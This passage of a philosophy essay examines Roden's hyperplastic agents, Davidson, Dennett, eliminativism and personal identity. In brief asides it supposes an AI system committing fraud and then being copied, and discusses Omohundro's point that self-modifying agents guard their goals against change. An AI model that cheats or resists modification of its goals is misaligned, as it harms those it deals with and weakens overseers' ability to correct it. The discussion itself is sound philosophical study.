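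Davidson's case against strict laws rests on how people attribute beliefs. Suppose a neuroscientist has always found a certain brain state in people who believe there is life on Mars. She then finds it in a man who denies this and bets heavily against it. Davidson thinks she should not conclude from the scan that he secretly believes it. To attribute a belief to someone is to fit it into a largely rational pattern with everything else he believes, wants and does, and further evidence can always change which pattern fits best. Descriptions of neurons don't have to meet this standard, so Davidson concludes that no law could tie the two kinds of description tightly together.

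### Roden's argument

Roden's argument runs as follows:

1. There could be a hyperplastic agent.
2. Every mental state of this agent is also some physical state, which the agent could alter so that the mental description no longer applied.
3. No laws connect the physical with the mental, so the agent cannot infer from the physical details of an alteration what it will believe or want afterwards.
4. Rough generalisations from past alterations would not help much, because they are reliable only while an agent's basic design stays fairly constant, and this agent's design can change completely.
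5. So the agent could not use the concepts of belief and desire to plan its alterations, predict its own behaviour or understand others of its kind.

A woman who believes that her train leaves at nine can expect to keep believing it unless she finds evidence against it. Roden says a hyperplastic agent could not assume this, because its next alteration might remove the belief however good the evidence for it. It could not assume this about other hyperplastic agents either. He adds that humans could not interpret such agents.

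Roden imagines the agent altering itself according to what he calls an Agenda, a list of what its alterations should achieve, while trying not to kill itself or lose its hyperplasticity. Because the agent cannot infer the mental results of its alterations, the Agenda can include only states that the agent could infer from its physical make-up. For example, it could include "cut the links between these two groups of cells" but not "stop minding the taste of milk".

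### Rough laws

Davidson's theory supports this argument less than it seems to, because it rules out only strict laws. Davidson says that if one kind of mental event has usually accompanied one kind of physical event, that is often a good reason to expect roughly the same in other cases. For example, we can predict that some people who drink a lot of alcohol will overestimate their abilities, although no strict law relates alcohol to self-assessment.

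Roden's 2018 article calls his assumption "modest" and describes it as the view that mental life depends on the body's physical state but is neither reducible to it nor "inferable from it". The last phrase could mean two things. Davidson denies that anyone could infer the mental from the physical by a law without exceptions, but Roden's conclusion requires that the agent could not infer it even with reasonable confidence. Davidson's theory does not imply this, so Roden's argument also depends on the claim that rough laws would fail for a being with an unstable design.

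The milk example also seems to rely on rough laws. To find the right groups of neurons, the agent must know which physical states go with which memories and expect that changing the links will end the unpleasantness. Roden could reply that the example only illustrates the agent's physical powers, or that it comes from an early stage, when the agent's design has changed little. In that case the agent starts with useful rough laws and would lose them only if it changed faster than it could learn new ones.

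A simple calculation gives Roden some support. Suppose that the agent plans 50 alterations to itself, and that each has a 97 per cent chance of producing the mental effect it expects. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 50 succeed is 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22 per cent. Even good rough laws can therefore become unreliable over a long series of changes. However, this assumes that the agent never checks its work. If it can notice each failure, undo it and retry once with the same odds, only 9 alterations in 10,000 will fail twice, and the chance that all 50 succeed rises to about 96 per cent.

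### Testing a copy

The agent could test an alteration safely by making a physical copy of itself and altering the copy first. If the copy stopped minding milk but also lost interest in its friends, the agent could try a different alteration. It would not need a law to infer the mental result, because it could learn what the copy thought by talking to it and watching what it did, as people do with one another. If the agent then altered itself in exactly the same way, it would have reason to expect the same result, because of supervenience. Engineers can already do something similar with a language model by changing the numbers in a copy and testing it before they replace the original.

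Roden does not discuss copies in his paper. He might say that the test is circular, because the agent would use folk psychology to understand the copy, and folk psychology is supposed to fail for hyperplastic beings. But he thinks it fails because a later alteration could make any prediction wrong, so the agent could question the copy before it altered itself again, or take away its editing tools during the test. Without the tools, the copy would differ slightly from the agent's future self, so the result would be less certain but still informative.

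If semantic externalism is true, as Davidson believed, what a thought is about depends partly on things outside the thinker, so a copy in a sealed laboratory might have some different thoughts from the original. This matters more for beliefs about particular people and places than for whether milk tastes unpleasant. A one-day test also would not show what would happen after a year, though the agent could run it for longer.

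Some philosophers think that supervenience is inconsistent with Davidson's denial of strict laws. If the altered copy does not mind milk, supervenience seems to imply that no exact physical duplicate of it could mind milk, which looks like a strict law. Davidson's defenders can answer that this is hardly a law, since it doesn't cover a being that differs by even a single atom. But the agent would be trying to produce a perfect duplicate, so even a law this narrow would apply.

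Testing a copy also avoids part of the problem with the drug that makes a father indifferent to his children, because the original agent could judge the altered copy by its own unchanged values. An agent that altered itself could keep a record of its former structure and restore it if the change went badly. But it might not want to change back, so it would have to set a timer in advance or leave the decision to an unaltered copy.

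### How much the agent would change

A hyperplastic agent need not make full use of its ability to rewrite itself. Suppose it alters one in every 10,000 of its parts each day and never alters the same part twice. After a year, more than 96 per cent of its parts will be unchanged. Its mind could still change greatly, because small changes can have large effects. Damage to a very small area of a human brain, for example, can take away the ability to speak. But the agent could test changes on copies of itself and avoid the small ones that have large effects.

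Roden's point about the next alteration would still apply, since the agent could always remove any of its beliefs. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson thought that physical events could always upset psychological generalisations about human beings too. The woman with a train to catch might hit her head tonight and forget when it leaves. We still predict what people will do, because such accidents are rare. A hyperplastic agent might alter itself every hour, which would make it much harder to predict. But unlike accidents, its alterations would be planned, and it could decide to make none until after it had caught its train.

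An agent that can rewrite any part of itself might have a strong reason to limit those changes. Omohundro argued that an agent with a goal usually has reason to prevent changes that would make it lose that goal. In *METAPLASTICITY*, Sierra quotes his warning that objectives left implicit in a program's structure are unlikely to survive later modifications. An agent that took no precautions might therefore drift as Roden expects, but one that understood the danger could write its goals down and protect them.

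Writing down its goals would not be enough for such a system to keep them. Sierra quotes a suggestion that the system's states might work like homonyms, whose meanings depend on context. An agent with the written goal "protect the bank" might at first look after a river bank and, after many changes to the rest of its mind, end up guarding a financial bank. To keep its original goal, it would also have to protect whatever gave the words their meaning. It would then be much more stable in practice than Roden's argument assumes, though it might still be able to change everything.

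Dealing with other agents could give a hyperplastic agent a further reason to stay stable. A firm would hesitate to pay the agent today for copper to be delivered next year if the agent might by then not care about keeping promises. The agent could reassure the firm by locking some of its own structure until the delivery. An agent that needed nothing from others would not have this reason.

### Whether the mental is reducible

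Roden assumes that Davidson's theory is right or could be repaired. If scientists found exact laws connecting physical states with beliefs and desires, the agent could calculate in advance how an alteration would affect its mind, and could put "stop minding the taste of milk" on its Agenda. Roden acknowledges that the matter is still disputed, since some philosophers defend forms of reduction that do not need such laws.

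The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism* examines several arguments for Davidson's position and finds gaps in them. One argument starts from holism, the idea that a belief explains behaviour only in combination with many other mental states. But measurement is holistic too. Nobody can assign lengths unless "longer than" is transitive, so that if a plank is longer than a table and the table is longer than a chair, the plank is longer than the chair. Yet physics still has laws about length. Davidson later accepted that holism alone could not rule out laws about the mental.

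Another argument against strict laws about the mental starts from indeterminacy, the claim that several interpretations of a person may fit all the facts equally well. If so, the physical facts might not determine which beliefs to attribute. But a law could list the acceptable interpretations as alternatives, or include only what they have in common. Davidson himself thought there would be no strict laws about the mental even without indeterminacy.

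The philosopher Jaegwon Kim reconstructed the argument in terms of rationality. Someone who believes that it is raining, and that if it is raining the match is off, should also believe that the match is off. Kim took basic principles like this one to be necessary, whereas the laws of physics could have been different. If strict laws connected each belief with a brain state, a physical law about those brain states could explain the principle, which would then no longer seem necessary. Kim concluded that no such connecting laws exist. However, his argument treats the principle as a strict law about what people will believe, and Davidson also rejects strict laws of that kind. The conflict might therefore come from the principle rather than the connecting laws.

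These gaps do not prove that reduction is possible, and even a successful reduction might not be useful in practice. Knowing the laws that govern air molecules does not let anyone forecast the weather on a particular day next year. Similarly, an agent might know all the laws connecting its circuits with its beliefs and still be unable to do the calculation in time. Roden could then no longer argue that the agent cannot predict its mind in principle, but he might still have a good case that it cannot do so in practice. That would depend on how fast the agent could calculate, which we cannot work out from Davidson's philosophy.

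### Whether such an agent is possible

The definition of a hyperplastic agent is difficult to satisfy if it means that no alteration could ever damage the agent, because an agent that could change any part of itself could presumably destroy the part that makes the changes. Roden says the agent would avoid alterations that killed it, which suggests a weaker reading in which the agent could make fine changes to any part of itself but would have to choose them carefully.

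An agent that can rewrite any part of itself might be physically impossible. It would need tools as fine as the changes it wanted to make, and those tools would also be parts it could alter. It would also need detailed information about its own structure. If it stored a complete record of that structure inside itself, the record would have to describe itself too. The agent could avoid this by inspecting one part at a time, but it would then have to predict the effects of each change without complete information about the rest.

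Roden grants much of this. In 2018 he called hyperplasticity an "ideal limit" and wrote that significant hyperplasticity "may not be possible in worlds like ours". He described his purpose as "salutary not demonstrative", meaning that the idea should make people less confident that human concepts of agency apply everywhere. A being that could exist only under different laws of physics can serve this purpose, but it is much weaker evidence about the successors that human technology might produce. Some of these successors might be able to rewrite their software but not their chips. They would be far more changeable than people, but whether folk psychology would work for them would depend on how much and how often they changed, and whether anyone could follow the changes.

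### What would follow if the argument worked

Roden calls his conclusion instrumental elimination. Hyperplastic beings would stop using the concepts of belief and desire because these no longer helped them predict or understand anything. He contrasts this with theoretical elimination, which would reject the concepts because the theory they belong to is flawed. The concepts could become useless to these beings even if they still had beliefs and desires.

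Roden's argument does not establish the stronger claim that hyperplastic beings would have no beliefs or desires at all, and it begins by supposing that the agent has mental states it could alter. Still, some theories of belief would lead from the weaker claim to the stronger one. For example, if nobody could predict a hyperplastic agent by taking the intentional stance, Dennett's account would give no reason to say that it had beliefs. Davidson may be committed to something similar, since he ties having beliefs to having a pattern of attitudes that others could find coherent. Someone who thinks beliefs are simply inner causes of behaviour could instead accept that the agent had beliefs that were useless for predicting it.

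The argument also does not imply the eliminativist claim that human beings lack beliefs. Roden contrasts the hyperplastic agent with "merely plastic" creatures, such as human beings, whose basic design stays fairly constant.

Roden does not make the separate claim that the hyperplastic being would not be an agent, and his minimal notion of agency requires only functional autonomy. The being would probably also pass Kenton and colleagues' test, because it would alter itself differently if the effects of doing so were different. It would fail Davidson's test if it really had no beliefs or desires.

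The Agenda makes it difficult to describe the being as having neither beliefs nor desires. It specifies what the being's structure should be, the being's information about itself represents what that structure is, and the being acts to remove the difference. These are the three features that List and Pettit require of any agent, and they closely resemble the usual roles of desire and belief. An observer who learned that the being wanted to keep its memory cool, and believed that cutting a certain link would help, could use ordinary folk psychology to predict that it would cut the link.

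Roden could answer that the agent would not need to attribute a desire to itself. It could predict from physics alone that the mechanism storing its Agenda would cause the cut. It might also replace the Agenda at any time. But an Agenda can guide a series of alterations only if it lasts until the series is finished. While it lasted, observers who could not inspect the mechanism could predict some of the agent's actions by attributing the desire to it. If the agent replaced its Agenda every second, they could no longer do this, but the agent would also struggle to finish any task that took a minute.

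## Whether there could be agents nobody can recognise

An observer could not tell from its behaviour whether a being that replaced its Agenda every second was an agent at all. In 2018 Roden asked whether we can even think of an agent that we could not recognise as one. The difficulty comes from three claims. Each has some appeal, but any two of them rule out the remaining one:

1. Nobody could interpret the behaviour of a radically alien being as action.
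2. Some radically alien beings would be agents.
3. If nobody could interpret a thing's behaviour as action, the thing is not an agent.

Roden presents the conflict as an argument between two sea monsters, Scylla and Charybdis. Scylla says that hyperplastic beings would be agents although nobody could recognise them as agents, so the concept of an agent covers things that nobody could apply it to. Charybdis finds it absurd that any concept could do that.

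*Promethean and Posthuman Freedom* (Roden, 2019) gives the example of a computational megastructure that drains the energy of an entire star, something with functional autonomy whose existence might be inconceivable to us. Suppose human technology eventually leads to one. It repairs itself, moves its panels and sometimes dims the star for a few hours, and generations of astronomers fail to work out what any of this is for. They could conclude that they have not tried hard enough, that the structure is not an agent, or that it is an agent nobody can interpret.

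### Radical interpretation

The best-known argument that agents must be interpretable comes from Davidson's account of how people understand one another. Radical interpretation is the task of working out what somebody means and believes without knowing either in advance. An interpreter needs to know what a speaker's words mean to find out what he believes, and vice versa. Davidson (1974) proposes in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* that the interpreter start from the sentences the speaker accepts as true.

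For example, a visitor to an island notices that a man accepts the sentence "Dova" when it is raining and rejects it when it is dry. "Dova" might mean that it is raining, in which case he is right, or that it is dry, in which case he is wrong every time. His behaviour fits both interpretations, so the visitor can make progress only by assuming that the man is right about most of what he can see. Philosophers call this the principle of charity. It allows for mistakes that the visitor can explain, such as the man accepting "Dova" when a neighbour's hose is spraying his roof.

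People do the same with speakers of their own language. In Davidson's example, your friend looks at a ketch and calls it a handsome "yawl", which is a similar boat with the rear mast in a different position. If he can see the boat clearly, he is probably using the word differently from you rather than misjudging the mast.

According to Davidson, "Charity is forced on us" because until an interpreter has matched the sentences a speaker accepts with sentences she accepts herself, there are no mistakes for her to find. So she can discover that a being has beliefs only by discovering that it is right, in her opinion, about most things. The astronomers have found nothing that the megastructure seems to be right or wrong about.

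### Languages that nobody could translate

The astronomers might suspect that the structure has a conceptual scheme, or way of organising experience, entirely different from theirs. Davidson argues that this suspicion makes no clear sense. He identifies a conceptual scheme with a set of languages that speakers can translate into one another, so a wholly alien scheme would need a language that we could not translate at all. It is tempting to say that there can be no such language, because any evidence that we could not interpret an activity would also be evidence that it was not speech. Davidson accepts this conclusion but not the shortcut, which simply makes translatability part of the definition of a language. His own argument is longer:

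1. People who believe in alien schemes say that a scheme either organises the world, or our experience of it, or else fits it.
2. To organise something is to arrange the things in it, as someone tidying a wardrobe arranges shoes and shirts. A language that sorted the objects and events we know would be very like our own.
3. A scheme that fits all the possible evidence is just one that is true. So an alien scheme would have to be largely true but untranslatable.
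4. The logician Alfred Tarski required a theory of truth for a language to yield, for each of its sentences, a statement such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". The second half of this statement translates the first. Davidson thinks that this captures our best understanding of truth, so we have no grasp of what it would be for sentences to be true but untranslatable.

He adds that a partial failure of translation does make sense, but only because we can notice it against the background of the sentences we can translate.

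One objection is that English speakers might be able to translate Saturnian, and Saturnians might be able to translate Plutonian, although nobody could translate Plutonian into English. Davidson answers that we would have to recognise that a Saturnian was translating Plutonian. If he told us so, we would start to wonder whether we had understood him.

This answer shows that we might never have good reason to believe the Saturnian, but he could still be telling the truth. Tarski's condition requires a translation into the language of whoever states the theory, which need not be English. Davidson himself concludes that we could not be in a position to judge that others had radically different concepts or beliefs, and he refuses to infer that all speakers share a single scheme. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) argues that there could be alternative schemes even if there were no untranslatable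 languages, and that Davidson's argument depends on an equivocation.

Someone who accepts Davidson's argument could still hold that the megastructure is an agent, provided people could eventually interpret it. The best reason to expect this is that the structure has to deal with the same world as the astronomers. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) imagines improving a thermostat. At first its few states could equally well be about the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, since the same device could control either. If engineers give it an eye that can spot shivering people, enough knowledge of geography to expect cold in Winnipeg in December, and the job of buying fuel, those other interpretations no longer fit. A structure that gets its energy from a star presumably has to respond to flares, so the astronomers might at least find states that represent flares.

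However, knowing that the structure protects its panels from flares might not help them explain why it dims the star. Anyone who relies on this reply must also be confident that human technology could never produce an agent too complicated for humans to understand, and a shared star is not enough to justify that confidence.

### Giving and asking for reasons

The philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom connect agency with the social practice of giving and asking for reasons. Roden (2019) explains that Sellars compares language to a game with three kinds of move. A driver who sees a red light and says "That's red" enters the game. She makes a move within it if she infers that the light is coloured, or that she has to stop, and she leaves it when she brakes. For Brandom (2018), making a claim means taking on a commitment. If a man says that the six o'clock ferry is running, understanding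 him involves knowing what he is committed to, what would entitle him to say it (a timetable, perhaps), and what would be incompatible with it, such as the harbour being closed.

Ray Brassier, a philosopher who builds on Sellars, thinks that a free agent follows rules that it can also represent and change, and that this requires language. On such a view, the megastructure would be an agent only if it took on commitments and could answer for them.

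Like Davidson's requirement of a shared language, this view would mean that babies and most animals are not agents. But a ten-month-old baby will crawl round a chair to reach a ball, and a dog that hears somebody pick up its lead will wait at the door. Most people would say that both are acting, though neither can give a reason.

People also interpret babies and dogs easily, and they learn something by doing so. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* argues that an animal looks for food in many different ways, in response to different sights and smells, and that no chemical explanation would group these behaviours together. We can group them by saying that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will get it some. Babies and dogs are therefore counterexamples to the claim that agents must take part in giving reasons, but not to the weaker claim that agents must be interpretable.

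A defender of Sellars and Brandom could say that the baby is becoming an agent, since her parents supply reasons for her ("You want the ball, don't you?") until she can supply her own. This may describe well how children learn, but it doesn't apply to the dog, which will never learn to give reasons.

### Who does the interpreting

Roden rejects the claim that agents must be interpretable. Its defenders say that agents are interpretable in principle, since they cannot claim that somebody has interpreted every agent. Roden calls this "ill-defined" unless they say what would do the interpreting, and each obvious candidate raises problems.

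If the interpreters are people as they are now, the megastructure would become an agent when an astronomer worked out how to interpret it as one, even though the structure itself had not changed. If they are people with unlimited time and training, agency would still depend on what a human brain can understand, and it is not clear why it should. A person filling in a tax return is an agent even though her dog could never work out why she is doing it.

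The remaining candidate is an idealised interpreter who knows all the relevant facts. Roden thinks the theories of Sellars and Brandom ultimately depend on one. But knowing the position of every panel would not tell her what counted as a reason for moving one. If she has only human ideas of what a reason is, she is just a very well-informed human. If she has whatever ideas the megastructure requires, the theory relies on a mind that nobody can describe. Roden's earlier objection applies in either case, because the interpreter's own agency is left unexplained, and adding another interpreter to explain it starts a regress.

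The regress stops if agents can interpret one another. *Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (2020) suggests that parts of Brandom's later work on Hegel can be read as an attempt to answer the problem Roden raises. In that work, Brandom compares the use of concepts to case law. A judge is bound by earlier decisions, and later judges decide whether she understood them correctly, so nobody outside the tradition has to determine what the law means.

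This seems a good answer to the regress, but it does not require any judge to be human. Two megastructures around neighbouring stars could hold each other to account for 10,000 years without any astronomer noticing. They would be agents by Brandom's standard, and no human could recognise them as agents.

The example also suggests that the original conflict arises partly because "nobody" is ambiguous. All three claims can be true of the two structures if "nobody" means "no human being" in the claim about alien beings and "no possible interpreter" in the claim about what agents must be like. The conflict remains for beings that could not interpret even one another, and Roden expects hyperplastic agents to be like this.

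Giving up the requirement that agents be interpretable makes it harder to explain why such beings count as agents. Jupiter's Great Red Spot has lasted for well over a century, and nobody can interpret it as acting. Anyone who says that the megastructure is an agent and the storm is not would have to point to some other difference between them. Functional autonomy might be that difference, because the megastructure repairs itself and could switch to another source of energy. But Roden no longer thinks that all agents have to maintain themselves, so he cannot use functional autonomy to distinguish agents from non-agents in general.

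### Powerful beings that are not agents

The astronomers could instead accept that nobody can interpret the megastructure and conclude that it is not an agent, however powerful it is. Roden objects that this makes agents whatever our practices lead us to call agents, which is unhelpful when the question is about a future that may contain neither us nor our practices. This objection seems weak, because people also invented the word "mammal", and it still applies to animals that lived before there were people.

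A more serious problem is that the conclusion might depend on the astronomers' ignorance, since somebody might interpret the structure next year. The conclusion also implies, oddly, that the megastructure would not be posthuman even if it had replaced humanity, because Roden stipulates that only agents can disconnect.

It is hard to see what evidence could show that the structure was an uninterpretable agent rather than a powerful non-agent. The astronomers could apply Kenton and colleagues' test by changing what its movements bring about. Suppose they put up a shield so that turning the northern panels no longer collects more light, and the structure begins to turn the southern panels instead. This would be some evidence of agency, but it would also give the astronomers a reason to say that the structure was trying to collect light, and they would have started to interpret it. Davidson's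 shortcut works better for agency than it did for speech, because evidence that something is pursuing an aim usually gives some indication of what the aim is.

If no possible interpreter could make any progress, the two descriptions would predict the same observations, and the dispute would be about how to use the word "agent". In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy argued that concepts such as belief have meaning only within approximate theories, and that it is a mistake to demand a definition that works in every conceivable state of the world. This is a reason not to expect an answer in every case. *There's no observer-independent fact of the matter*, a discussion of Dennett on the AI Alignment Forum, goes much further and claims that even we are neither really agents nor really non-agents.

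Dennett himself did not go so far, because he thought that whether the intentional stance succeeds is an objective matter.

### Dennett's Martians

Dennett defended this view against an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick. We can predict a lectern by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but Dennett did not count the lectern as a believer, because we already knew that it would stay where it was. Nozick imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict human beings particle by particle. They would no more need to attribute beliefs to us than we do to a lectern, so it might seem that we have beliefs only from the point of view of less clever observers.

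Dennett replied that the Martians would miss something real. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors, and predict each movement of his fingers and each vibration of his vocal cords. They might still fail to see that countless other movements, by him or someone else, would have had the same effect on the market. No shared physical feature sets these movements apart, but they are all ways of ordering 500 shares.

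He also imagined a contest between a Martian and a human being. Both hear Mrs Gardner take a telephone call from somebody who is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks for a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating details such as how the driver will brake at a junction five miles away to avoid a collision, and the human's success looks like magic to him.

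Dennett noticed that this story is flawed, because a Martian who competes with a human being already treats her as having beliefs. He thought the Martians would in any case have to see themselves as having beliefs, because they observe, form theories and communicate. So they would have the concepts they needed to understand us, even if they never thought of applying them to us.

### Patterns that people might miss

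Human beings could be in the Martians' position with a successor. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) counts a pattern as real if a description that uses it is shorter than a full list of the data. One of his examples is a picture of 900 black or white dots, which form five black bars with some dots the wrong colour. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Suppose that describing the bars takes 50 bits and identifying each wrong dot takes 10. With 20 wrong dots, the description takes 50 + 20 × 10 = 250 bits, so the bars are a real pattern.

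Dennett argues that giving a whole picture a name, such as "F", would not make every description short. His reason is that the name would have to belong to a system with a name for every possible picture of 900 dots, and most of those names would be about as long as the full list of dots.

On this account a pattern exists if there is a shorter description, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Dennett admits that "indiscernible pattern" sounds self-contradictory, since a pattern is something to recognise, but he says that creatures with other senses or interests might easily see patterns that are invisible to us. People who see the bars at a glance would probably miss them in a string of letters and digits that encoded the same dots.

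This gives the phrase "interpretable in principle" a meaning that does not depend on choosing an interpreter. The megastructure would be interpretable if some description of its aims and beliefs were much shorter than a list of its movements, even if no human could find that description. The description would have to be about aims, because the bars in the picture are a real pattern but the picture has no aims. Dennett's account therefore allows for agents that no human could recognise, but not for agents without any such pattern. A being that rewrote its aims every second might have no such pattern.

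The pattern might be invisible to the astronomers because it was slow. If the structure took 400 years over each decision, someone who studied it for 50 years would see only an eighth of one decision. The astronomers would have the right concepts and lack only time. They would be worse off if the shortest description of the pattern used concepts that no human had, because they would then need a reason to call it agency instead of something else.

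The astronomers would also be worse off than the Martians because they probably could not predict the structure's behaviour from physics. No general method can find the shortest description of a body of data, so centuries of failing to find aims in the structure's behaviour would not prove that it had none. The astronomers would have better grounds for denying that it was an agent if they found a simple fixed rule that accounted for everything it did.

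## Whether agency can be left out of an account of what exists

If the astronomers found a fixed rule behind everything the megastructure did, they could stop asking what it wanted. Eliminativists think we could give up some of our ideas about minds, because nothing in the world corresponds to them. They differ over which ideas to give up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, the eighteenth-century philosopher Baron d'Holbach was an eliminativist about free will, while David Hume was arguably one about the self, because he denied that experiences have a lasting owner.

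Someone who wants to leave agency out of an account of what exists might remove beliefs and desires, the self, or action. Removing one need not remove the others. On the definition of minimal agency, a bacterium swimming towards sugar acts, though hardly anyone thinks it has beliefs. If Hume was right that there is no lasting self, a hungry woman can still want soup and walk to the kitchen. In *Mental Reality* (1994), the philosopher Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, creatures rooted to the ground that have beliefs and desires about the weather but cannot act. Jebari and Lundborg would have to deny that these creatures have desires, since they define a desire as a disposition to act.

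### Beliefs and desires

Paul Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, gave the best-known argument for removing beliefs and desires. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Folk psychology is a theory. It explains behaviour by rough laws, such as "anyone who fears that p wants p to be false". Here p stands for any statement, much as m stands for any mass in a law of physics.
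2. Any theory can turn out to be false, and the things it describes may then not exist. Chemists gave up phlogiston, for example, which they had thought escaped from burning wood.
3. Folk psychology has a poor record as a theory.
4. So neuroscientists may one day discard it, beliefs and desires included, instead of discovering what beliefs and desires are in the brain.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. Churchland says that folk psychology explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, memory or how a fielder catches a ball on the run. He says it cannot explain how babies learn, because it treats learning as storing beliefs, and babies have to learn how to form beliefs. He also thinks that we explain one another hardly any better than Sophocles did, and that the theory is now used to explain less than it once was, since people used to attribute moods to the wind and the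 sea as well. Finally, he argues that physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience all support one another, but beliefs and desires have no clear place among them.

The last complaint is the strongest. Failing to explain sleep counts against folk psychology only if it was meant to explain sleep. The charge of stagnation leaves out the work of twentieth-century decision theorists, who put numbers on beliefs and desires and worked out the mathematics of combining them. Churchland himself concluded only that elimination is a serious possibility.

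Action could survive even if Churchland is right. He imagines people whose brains communicate directly by radio, much as the two halves of one brain communicate through a cable of about 200 million nerve fibres. Even at one bit a second per fibre, that cable would carry 400,000 times as much as spoken English, which he puts at under 500 bits a second. People linked this way might give up language and understand one another without attributing beliefs or desires. He thinks the link would greatly improve hockey teams, so he evidently expects these people to go on playing hockey. If they really had no beliefs or desires, then on Davidson's account they would not be acting. But they would pass Kenton and colleagues' test, because they would play differently if the rules changed.

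In *From Scripture to Fantasy*, the novelist R. Scott Bakker (2017) proposes an explanation of why beliefs and desires seem so obvious to us. He starts from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's work on how patients remember painful medical procedures. Patients rate the pain by its worst moment and its end, ignoring how long the procedure lasted, and they don't notice that they have ignored it. Bakker thinks we are just as blind to the workings of our own brains. A brain cannot track the countless causes of what it does, so people explain themselves and one another with shortcuts that leave those causes out. He thinks philosophers who reflect on these shortcuts mistake them for a view of real things called goals, reasons and rules.

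Shortcuts work only in suitable conditions, and these evolved among small groups of humans. In *Crash Space*, Bakker (2017) predicts that these shortcuts will become less reliable the more we change ourselves. *Welcome to the Crash Space we call Eaarth*, a 2015 post, goes further and concludes that understanding things in terms of meaning and purpose will become impossible.

AI could have the same effect without any change to human brains. Bakker (2026), in *The ‘Sapir Line’ and the Ongoing AI Apocalypse*, argues that people cooperate through unconscious signals, which are safe only while nobody can decode them, and that companies will use AI to decode and exploit them. In a 2025 essay, he describes an experiment in which people in a brain scanner play a simple computer game of catch, thinking that two other people control the other players. After a while the program stops throwing them the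 ball, and they feel the pain of rejection, although nobody has rejected them.

This experiment shows that people react to minds that are not there, but not that explaining behaviour by goals fails whenever conditions are new. Human minds evolved long before there were chess programs, yet "it wants to win" predicts a chess program's moves well. An explanation can also be a shortcut and still refer to something real. A fielder can catch a high ball by running so that he always looks up at it at the same angle. He ignores its speed, its spin and the wind, but the method works because the angle changes if he is heading for the wrong place. Bakker has a better case against philosophers' theories of what goals and reasons are, since people can explain behaviour by goals without knowing what goals are, just as a fielder can use his method for years without learning any physics.

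### The charge of self-refutation

A popular objection is that nobody can coherently claim that there are no beliefs. The claim has meaning only if it expresses a belief and an intention to communicate. If there were no beliefs, the claim would be meaningless and so could not be true.

Paul Churchland answers with a parallel that he credits to Patricia Churchland. In the seventeenth century, many people thought that living things differed from dead ones by containing a substance called vital spirit. They could have argued that anyone who denied this would, if right, have no vital spirit, and so would be dead and unable to say anything meaningful. That argument assumes the theory in dispute, just as the objection to eliminativism assumes that words get their meaning from beliefs and intentions.

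The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker pressed the charge further in *Saving Belief* (1987). She asked how an eliminativist could distinguish a sincere assertion from a lie, or say that anybody had good reason to accept eliminativism. In a later essay, she asked whether a scientific theory could be well confirmed and yet impossible to accept rationally. The parallel with vital spirit is weaker here, because biologists went on to explain life in other terms, but eliminativists have not yet explained assertion and evidence without belief. Then again, nobody in the seventeenth century had explained life without vital spirit. So eliminativists have much left to explain, but nobody has shown that they contradict themselves. William Lycan defends folk psychology, but he lists this charge among several arguments he does not rely on.

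Even if nobody could truthfully assert that there are no agents, that would not establish much about a singularity. A world that contained only machines might still have no agents, just as many rooms have nobody speaking in them although nobody can truthfully say "nobody is speaking". A person can also deny that an AI system has beliefs without denying that she has any herself.

Predictive success is a better defence of folk psychology. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), the philosopher Jerry Fodor imagines a stranger phoning him from Arizona to invite him to lecture. Fodor agrees to come on a certain flight, and from those few words the stranger can predict which airport he will be at several days later. Churchland grants that folk psychology has successes like this. But he points out that alchemists could also do a good deal with metals, and he thinks they owed this more to skills passed from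 master to apprentice than to their theory.

A theory's success doesn't prove that everything in it exists. Ptolemy's followers predicted the positions of the planets by supposing that each planet moved on a circle whose center moved on another circle. Later astronomers kept the planets but dropped these circles, which don't exist. A future science might likewise do without belief and desire as we conceive of them, but it would have to keep something that causes Fodor to get to the airport.

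### The self

Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), held that a person is nothing more than a brain, a body and a series of connected events. In one of his cases, surgeons transplant each half of a man's brain into a different body, and both patients wake up with his memories and character. They can't both be him, since there are two of them, and neither has a better claim. Parfit concluded that we could know everything that had happened without knowing which of them, if either, was the original man, because there was no further fact to know.

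He thought that people exist in the way nations do, and that a complete description of reality need not mention them. We could describe the hungry woman impersonally by saying that a wish for soup occurred in a certain body and caused that body to walk to a kitchen. This description leaves out the owner of the wish but keeps the wish and the walking.

Buddhist philosophers had defended a similar view long before. The fifth-century monk Buddhaghosa wrote in *The Path of Purification* that there are deeds but no doer. Early Buddhist texts identify morally significant action with intention, so this tradition denies that a lasting self exists but still treats intention as central.

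It then has to explain why anyone deserves punishment for what an earlier person did. *The Questions of King Milinda*, an ancient dialogue, answers with the example of a thief who takes some mangoes and argues that they are not the ones the owner planted. The monk Nagasena replies that the thief is still guilty, because the mangoes he took grew from the planted ones. In the same way, the person on trial grew from the person who did the deed.

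This seems a good answer for people, who each have only one later self at a time. But suppose an AI system commits fraud and somebody then makes a thousand copies of it. All the copies come from the system that committed the fraud. That would be a good reason to inspect every copy for the same tendency to cheat, but it is hard to see how a fixed penalty could apply to all of them.

Copying might also cause a successor to lose the sense of self. Shanahan (2012), in *Satori Before Singularity*, argues that evolution built human minds to protect an individual organism, so we can hardly avoid thinking of ourselves as subjects separate from the world. He adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher John Campbell and imagines AI systems that regularly split and merge. Each new system inherits memories from those it came from and lasts long enough to finish a train of thought. Descartes could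 doubt everything except "I think, I am", but Shanahan suggests that these systems would conclude only that "there is thought". They could still investigate the world and, for practical purposes, tell themselves apart from other things.

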